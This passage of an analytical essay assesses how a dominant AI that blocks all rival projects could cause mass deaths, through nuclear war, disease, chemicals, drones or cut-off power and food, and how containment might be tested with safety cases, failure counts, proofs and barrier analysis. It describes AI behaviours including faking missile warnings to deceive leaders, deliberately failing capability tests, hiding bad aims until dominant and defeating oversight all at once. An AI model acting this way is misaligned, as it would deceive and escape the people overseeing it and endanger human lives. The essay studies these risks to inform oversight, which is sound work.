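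The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three methods human researchers thought of. One reader replied that critics who say this should at least describe another method. Three people's failure to find a reliable method is weak evidence that none exists, but nobody can estimate how likely an undescribed method is to work. The argument that an AI could cause extinction is therefore stronger if it rests on what an AI in control could do slowly rather than on an unknown weapon.

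### Nuclear weapons

An AI that wanted nuclear weapons would not have to build any. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia hold about 86% of the total, based on country figures from SIPRI (2026). The total fell slightly during 2025 because the number of retired warheads fell, while the number available for use rose by about 130. Around 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 of these were on alert (The Wire, *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*, 2026).

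Explosions alone could not kill everyone. To do so, each of the 12,187 warheads would have to kill about 656,000 people, with no overlap. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Most modern warheads are much more powerful, but after the first few thousand there would be no large cities left to hit.

In a nuclear war, famine would probably kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, where it can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled this in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022, and the table gives three of their cases.

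| War | Warheads used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small war | 100, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger war | 250, each about seven times as powerful | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400, each about seven times as powerful | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

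The famine figures are much less certain than the others, because they depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that very little soot would rise that high. The famine model also assumes that countries stop trading food. Even so, in the smallest war, which uses about 1% of the world's military stockpiles, the explosions alone would kill more than twice as many people as Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. In the largest war, the people killed by the explosions and those left without food add up to about 5.7 billion. That is well short of everyone, which fits RAND's finding about extinction.

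Several steps that involve people stand between an AI and a nuclear launch. The details vary between countries, but generally satellites and radars detect a possible attack, officers judge whether the warning is genuine, and a national leader decides whether to respond. Staff then send an order with codes that prove where it came from, and crews check the codes before they launch. A leader could also order a first strike without warning of an attack.

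The RAND team considered three ways an AI could interfere:

- **A government gives it a role.** Officials deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions, perhaps to save time.
- **It deceives people.** It might spread false messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to attack, or feed false signals to the equipment that warns of missiles.
- **It takes control without permission.** It breaks into the command system through a computer network.

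Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI could increase the risk of nuclear escalation when armed forces use it inside, around or against nuclear command systems. Some of these dangers don't require an AI with bad aims.

A singleton must already have dealt with nuclear weapons somehow, because an arsenal that could destroy it would threaten its supremacy. This doesn't mean it could fire them. A launch fails if any one step fails, so an AI could make an arsenal useless by jamming its communications and still have no way to produce an order that a submarine crew would obey. Taking over a command system may also be harder than breaking into a company, since governments can isolate the most important parts from outside networks.

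Deception avoids most of this difficulty because the deceived people would complete the remaining steps themselves. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that several American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An AI trying to start a war could fake a more realistic attack and support it with false reports from other sources.

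In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If governments keep this commitment, it rules out the first of RAND's three possibilities, but it gives less protection against deception, because a human could still make the decision after being deceived.

Starting a nuclear war would be a poor plan for most AIs that had already stopped all rival AI, because it would destroy power stations, data centres and the workers who maintain them. An AI that had few protected sites and still depended on people would risk its own survival. A careless or badly mistaken AI might start a war anyway, and so might a human ruler who commanded an obedient AI.

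Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons. This would help whatever an AI's aims turned out to be, since nobody can launch a dismantled warhead. But the reductions would have to be very deep, because a hundred small warheads are enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are much less suited than pathogens to killing on a global scale, because poison does not reproduce. A hundred times as much poison can harm at most about a hundred times as many people, and usually fewer, since an attacker hits the most crowded places first and people elsewhere take shelter. Wind and rain also carry much of the poison away from its target. An attacker who wants to kill millions therefore needs factories to make the poison and vehicles or aircraft to deliver it to many places.

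In the First World War, armies used roughly 124,000 tonnes of poison gas, which killed about 90,000 people, or one for every 1.4 tonnes. At that rate, killing ten million people would take about 14 million tonnes. An attack on civilians today would take less, because many of those soldiers had masks and modern nerve agents are far deadlier.

The worst industrial accident happened in 1984, when about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and soon killed at least 3,800 people. The victims had no masks, and many were asleep nearby. Ten million deaths would still take about 2,600 such leaks, each next to a crowded city.

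Small groups have managed far less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained chemists, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people and injured many more. An AI could not easily seize enough existing chemical weapons either, because by July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Thousands of nuclear warheads, by contrast, still exist.

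AI first caused alarm about chemical weapons because it could design molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which drug discovery researchers took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and others predicted to be deadlier than any known chemical weapon.

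Urbina and colleagues did not make any of these molecules, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions were. Anyone who wanted to use a new poison would also have to work out how to make it, keep it stable and deliver it. A poison ten times as toxic might cut the quantity needed to a tenth, but an attack on millions of people would still require a large operation. The researchers showed that AI could help design poisons, but design was never the main obstacle to killing on that scale, because armies have had deadly poisons for more than a century.

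General AI models have since become capable enough to worry their developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* reports that Anthropic said in its February 2026 "Sabotage Risk Report" for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model could potentially facilitate efforts to develop chemical weapons. Such help matters most to a terrorist group that would otherwise fail. A singleton that controlled the chemical industry would hardly need a new poison, because it could make enormous quantities of one that chemists already understand.

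### Power, food and medicine

An AI could also kill people by no longer supplying what they need to live. In a scenario RAND wrote for a 2025 exercise, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Most large cities need electricity to pump clean water, treat sewage and keep food cold. Without it, petrol stations can't easily pump fuel, so lorries stop delivering food, and hospitals lose power once their generators run out of fuel.

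Puerto Rico shows how many people might die in a long power cut even with outside help. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's electricity grid in September 2017, and some areas had no power for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died by the following February, about 0.09% of the population. The same rate worldwide would mean about seven million deaths. The storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, but the island also received food, fuel and generators from elsewhere, which no country could send if they all lost power together.

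Withholding insulin could kill nearly as many people. About nine million people have type 1 diabetes, and most of them would die within weeks without it. A few large companies make most of the world's supply.

Food matters most. In the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, the government took grain from villages based on false reports of record harvests. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million, all above Sotala's threshold. Few of the officials responsible wanted to starve anyone, and most of the deaths required no weapon. But many thousands of people had to collect the grain and keep hungry families from taking it back.

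These routes need less skill than a weapon does. An AI that wants to damage a power grid from outside has to break in, get past the grid's safety systems and keep engineers from repairing the damage. An AI that already runs the grid only has to stop sending power or send it somewhere else. A test for knowledge of weapons would not detect this danger, because the AI needs only the knowledge it uses for its ordinary work.

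Mass harm could also happen without any wish to kill. An AI might prioritise its own data centres during an electricity shortage, or a ruler might order it to cut off a rebellious province.

An AI that blocks rivals by force can probably disrupt electricity and food supplies, and its owners may have chosen to let it run them. But blocking rivals doesn't automatically give an AI control of these supplies, since an AI that only reports illegal projects to governments would have none.

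People could survive by going back to older methods. Engineers might run some power stations by hand, if they still knew how and the AI did not interfere. Hundreds of millions of people live on small farms that grow much of their own food. Withholding supplies could kill billions in cities, but it would probably not cause extinction unless the AI also prevented people from farming.

### Comparing the routes

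Armed drones are another possible method, and as with chemical weapons, the harm grows with the quantity used. If each drone could kill one person, killing ten million people would take at least ten million drones. That requirement offers limited reassurance, because Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year. Maas and colleagues discuss swarms of autonomous weapons as a possible source of global catastrophe, and the barriers to using them that way.

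The table compares these methods for an AI that blocks its rivals by itself, without relying on governments to enforce its decisions.

| Route | Scale it could reach | Outside resources needed | Human cooperation needed | What blocking rivals supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Billions of deaths. Extinction only if the AI also reached isolated survivors | Laboratories and materials, but only a small initial quantity | Skilled laboratory workers, unless robots could replace them | Freedom from police, and surveillance for finding survivors |
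| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions from explosions, perhaps billions from famine | None beyond existing arsenals | Leaders and crews, who might act because the AI had deceived them | Skill at breaking into networks, but not necessarily the power to launch |
| Chemical weapons | Thousands per attack. Millions only with a very large industry | Factories, raw materials and transport | Many workers, unless machines could replace them | Freedom from inspectors, but not the factories |
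| Heat-trapping gases | Extinction, on RAND's estimate | Hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas | A large chemical industry's workforce for years | Less need for secrecy, and time |
| Withholding power, food or medicine | Millions to billions | None if the AI already runs these systems | Little to stop supplies, more to keep people from taking them back | Often the access, and usually the skill to disrupt |
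| Armed drones | Up to about one death per drone | Millions of drones | Factory workers, unless machines could replace them | Surveillance for finding people, but not the drones |

Nuclear war and withholding supplies are the clearest routes to millions of deaths. Both use existing systems, so an AI would need control of them more than new inventions. Disease could kill on the same scale with a much smaller operation, but producing and releasing a suitable pathogen is difficult. Chemical weapons and drones would need a huge industry, which a singleton might have but a hidden or newly built AI would not.

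The RAND team took extinction seriously only for disease and heat-trapping gases, and each route has a large obstacle. The gases would require an industry that people would notice years before the heat killed them. Disease would leave isolated survivors, and to pursue them the AI would have to keep running after the workers who maintained its computers had died. Both obstacles are smaller for an AI that prevents all rivals, because people who noticed the gases might be unable to do anything, and an AI with no deadline could wait until robots could maintain its computers.

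The RAND team thought that general-purpose robots would have to be common before an AI could carry out the pathogen scenario without human help. The Observatory replied that an AI could hire or persuade people, and one of its readers thought existing drones might be good enough to spread a disease. People may help with the early stages if they don't know the plan, but they are much less likely to help hunt the last survivors, when the purpose would be obvious and they would be among the next to die.

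That makes the spread of robots one of the most important things to watch. According to another RAND paper, millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although their benefits will probably outweigh the risks in most settings. An AI that could find a dozen chips hidden in an ordinary office could probably also find a village in a remote valley. But to kill the people there, it would need machines that could reach them and keep working after the factories making spare parts had lost their human staff.

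## How containment could be tested, and what the tests can show

Before letting an AI stop every rival project, its makers would want to know whether it could cause a catastrophe, because they might be unable to correct a mistake afterwards. They could test what it can do, count how often it misbehaves, try to prove that it is harmless, or examine the barriers meant to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

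Industries from healthcare to high-rise building collect such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case for an AI in a laboratory, where its makers can switch it off, therefore doesn't cover the same AI once it controls the world's data centres.

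### Showing that an AI is unable to cause harm

An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current AI. Developers list the abilities that would make serious harm possible and set a red line for each. They then test the AI on a set of tasks and compare its scores with the red lines, looking for evidence that it crosses none of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and it comes with a warning that such a case might not be sound even for near-future AI systems.

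An inability argument that succeeded would show that the AI was contained, so nobody would need to know its motives.

An AI that can block rivals can't pass every test meant to show that it lacks dangerous abilities, because developers test for the hacking skills it needs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers a cyber inability argument, which holds that an AI is safe because it lacks the skills to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. That argument fails for an AI that can hack into a rival's data centre and shut it down.

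Its makers would instead have to make a separate case for each kind of harm. For disease, they might show that the AI can't replace the experts needed to develop a new pathogen, which is roughly what Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about, but known pathogens would need a separate argument. For nuclear weapons, they would have to show that the AI can neither enter the command systems nor deceive the people who run them, and nobody can test that deception on real leaders in a real crisis. Tests of skill would show little about chemical weapons, power or food, because the main limit on the harm the AI could do there is what it controls.

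One route is enough to cause a catastrophe, so all of these arguments have to be right. If the makers were 95% sure of each of five arguments, and any errors in them were independent, they could be only about 77% sure that all five were right.

Test results also depend on the abilities and tools the AI can use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards might fail, points out that several moderate abilities can together make effective action possible, so testers who examine each one separately may miss the danger. An AI that was safe with restricted access may become dangerous when somebody connects it to more powerful tools. Testers might give an AI only a few programs on an isolated computer, but as a singleton it might have the world's laboratories and factories.

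Succeeding at a test proves that an AI can do something, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. An AI could also fail on purpose, since models sometimes recognise tests. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set limits beyond which they stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even when a model fails a test despite trying to pass, the result may not hold for long. A safety case that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range would have needed replacing when the next model arrived.

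Some tests have also become too easy for the strongest models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes. The upper end of that estimate was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Shutting down every AI project in the world would take skilled people far longer than that, so these tests can't show whether an AI could do it.

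InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model can design a pathogen. A strict enough limit could keep an AI too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that AI would probably also be too weak to block rivals by itself.

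### Counting failures

If tests can't show that an AI lacks a dangerous ability, people could try to show that it won't use that ability. They would put the AI in many situations where it could do harm and count how often it does. Such tests do catch problems. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found it less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more willing to act without permission, according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

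Suppose that an AI instead gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%. With any higher failure rate, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

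If a thousand trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. The same calculation applies to claims that an AI is unable to do a dangerous task. An AI that failed at the task 12 times out of 12 might still succeed up to 22% of the time.

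Even a rate of one in a million may not be low enough. Suppose an AI has a thousand opportunities a year to cause a catastrophe, and a one-in-a-million chance of taking each. It would have almost a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century.

Making so many trials independent would be much harder than paying for them. Three million would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. If testers wrote 1,000 scenarios and ran each 3,000 times with small changes, they would learn a great deal about those scenarios, but the bound for a new scenario might be closer to 3/1,000 than to 3/3,000,000.

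Current AI systems also don't have a clean record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

But this method's greatest weakness for a singleton is that the bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Nobody can run a trial in which an AI really has no rivals and nobody can switch it off. Until an AI is in that position, it has a reason to behave well even if its aims are terrible, which is why Bostrom warned of a treacherous turn.

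More trials would not reveal whether an AI is hiding bad aims. Suppose testers believe there is a 10% chance that an AI has bad aims and will hide them until it is dominant, and a 90% chance that its aims are good. Both kinds of AI would pass every trial. After three million passes, the testers should still put the chance of bad aims at 10%, because the results were equally likely either way.

Testers might try to convince the AI that it had already won. They would have to simulate a whole world well enough to fool an AI capable of finding hidden projects in the real one. If the AI suspected a test, it might behave well as a precaution. Christiano hoped that such doubt would make even a dominant AI kind. But an AI that passed the test because of its doubts might behave differently once it was sure it was not being tested.

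An AI that never planned to deceive anyone could also change its behaviour once it became dominant. It would have options it never had in training, such as redirecting a continent's electricity, and its earlier behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would use them. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about arrangements between people and AI in general, which is that success under a limited range of conditions is evidence only within that range. Testers could extend the range by gradually giving an AI more power, but eventually they would have to give it enough to block rivals, and a failure after that might be the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

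### Proving that a program is harmless

A proof that a program never causes harm would cover every situation, including those that nobody can stage in a test. It would require the program's code and an exact definition of harm. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no general method can decide which programs are harmful.

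The argument uses the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

The proof about harm has six steps:

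1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
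5. Give the new program to the checker. A correct answer about harm is also a correct answer about whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and has some way of harming people. A system that contained it perfectly would have to predict whether it would harm people, so that system can't exist either.

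The theorem is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define an AI as containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A more cautious checker could approve only programs it could prove harmless and reject the rest, including many safe ones. The proof doesn't rule out such a checker, or a sealed box that lets nothing out. Both would make the AI less useful, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence.

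People can also prove things about particular programs, such as that a program which only prints one word will stop. Engineers use formal verification, techniques for proving that software behaves correctly, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think these techniques are no use for a superintelligence, because they work only on very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world.

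One of the paper's examples, the busy beaver, has since become more encouraging. A busy beaver is a tiny program for an idealised computer that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify all busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers couldn't prove that about 40 others would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration finished a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that eventually stops takes more steps than that. No one is close to a similar proof for six-state programs, and the paper mentions one that runs for more than 10^36534 steps. A problem with no general solution can therefore still be solved in particular cases, although a slightly larger case may be impossible to solve in practice.

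For a blocking AI, the practical obstacles matter more than the theorem. A proof would need an exact definition of harm and an accurate model of everything the AI could affect, including power grids, armies and people's decisions. Today's models are also networks of billions of numbers set by training, with no readable design to check. If the AI rewrote itself to stay ahead of hidden rivals, each new version would need a new proof.

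Proof is more promising for the software around a weaker AI. If an AI's only job were to report illegal projects to governments, engineers might prove that this software let out only reports, but they could not prove that governments would respond sensibly to a false report.

The theorem also limits how well an AI can block its rivals. No general test can separate every dangerous program from every harmless one, so the AI must either miss some dangerous programs or forbid some harmless ones. To miss none, it would probably have to restrict a great deal of ordinary computing.

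The lack of a proof that a program is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and, for practical purposes, trust them. But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same trust would be reasonable for a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways that are hard to predict.

### Examining the barriers

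Even if nobody can prove an AI harmless, something else might stop the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a pathway-and-barrier approach, which starts with a possible route to disaster and lists what could interrupt it, with the evidence for each barrier. Like a fault tree, it breaks a catastrophe into parts, but it doesn't assign probabilities. In their main example, an AI-related process affects the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and people can't preserve or rebuild enough afterwards. Every step needs its own evidence, because proving that an AI can shut down a power grid doesn't prove that engineers could never restart it.

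The table applies Sienicki and Sienicki's barriers to an AI that has blocked every rival despite resistance. They use "containment" to mean limits on an AI's permissions, tools and network access, so this barrier appears in the table as "limits on access".

| Barrier | Who maintains it today | Who maintains it once the AI is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the AI's aims | Its developers | The AI, if nobody can retrain it |
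| Evaluation of its abilities and behaviour | Developers and outside testers | Testers, with whatever access the AI allows |
| Limits on access | The company's engineers | Perhaps nobody, because blocking rivals requires wide access |
| Governance, including laws and decisions about use | Company boards, regulators and courts | Officials, as long as the AI obeys them |
| Intervention to stop harm already under way | Operators, security teams, police and armies | The same people, unless the AI disables or misleads them |
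| Preservation and recovery | Hospitals, engineers, farmers and isolated communities | Mainly farmers and isolated communities, who depend least on the AI |

Several barriers together can seem very strong after only a little testing. Thirty trials without a failure put the upper bound on one barrier's failure rate at about 10%. If six barriers each failed 10% of the time, independently, all six would fail together about once in a million trials. Testing the six barriers separately would take 180 trials, while establishing the same bound by testing them together would take about three million.

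That calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards can fail together if they share infrastructure, institutions, models or mistaken assumptions. An AI that escapes human authority can defeat evaluation, access limits, governance and intervention all at once. If only alignment and recovery remained, and each failed 10% of the time, the same calculation would put the risk at 1%, 10,000 times higher than before.

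The method also helps to show which kind of disaster a barrier prevents. In simplified notation, Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for the total probability of a permanent disaster is

P = c(1 − Q) + s.

Here c is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that, after one, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control. The last term, s, is the chance of reaching one of those permanent outcomes without such a catastrophe. If c is 10%, Q is 90% and s is 20%, the catastrophe contributes only 1 percentage point of the 21% total risk of a permanent outcome. Better hospitals and food stores could reduce that 1 point but would barely reduce the other 20.

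For a singleton, s could easily be the larger part, because people might live comfortably under an AI they could never remove. Barriers against that outcome have to work before the AI takes control. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and the practical ability to replace an AI.

Barrier analysis can't cover a pathway that nobody has thought of, which is the Existential Risk Observatory's objection to RAND's study of extinction. The number of barriers listed also doesn't show how well they work. The method is most useful for finding barriers that would still work if humans lost authority, such as nuclear disarmament and local food production.

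### Who would do the testing

Someone has to run these tests and be able to act on the results. In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that it has given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, although they can't see user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its assessments without a company veto, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Anthropic may ask it to remove certain kinds of information, but METR may tell the public that it has done so.

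Anthropic's other arrangements are less independent. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

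A METR study published on 5 November shows how removing information can limit what readers can verify. Anthropic had invited METR to examine how fast its models were improving, in a project separate from the embedded evaluations, and METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

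OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but concludes that the access is nowhere near an employee's:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success.
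- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They also can't read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

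OpenAI's other September proposal would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody outside the training team would write a report looking for flaws in each case. Senior leaders would then review it, and any one of them could stop the run.

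By 18 November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. This is progress, since a single doubtful leader could halt a dangerous run, but OpenAI still both writes and judges the safety cases. Its later plan for limits on superintelligence would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom notes that the plan does not specify how anyone would enforce this.

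All of these arrangements depend on the examined company's cooperation. Even when METR assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it could publish only the private information that each company approved. Companies cooperate partly because they fear courts, regulators and losing customers to competitors. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a singleton's examiners would lack the backing that bank examiners have from a government that can close the bank.

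Examiners might also lack the tools to understand what they saw. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents often missed key details or were overconfident. People examining a more capable AI would need even more help from AI. If the AI they were examining had blocked all its rivals, that help could come only from much weaker systems or from the AI itself.
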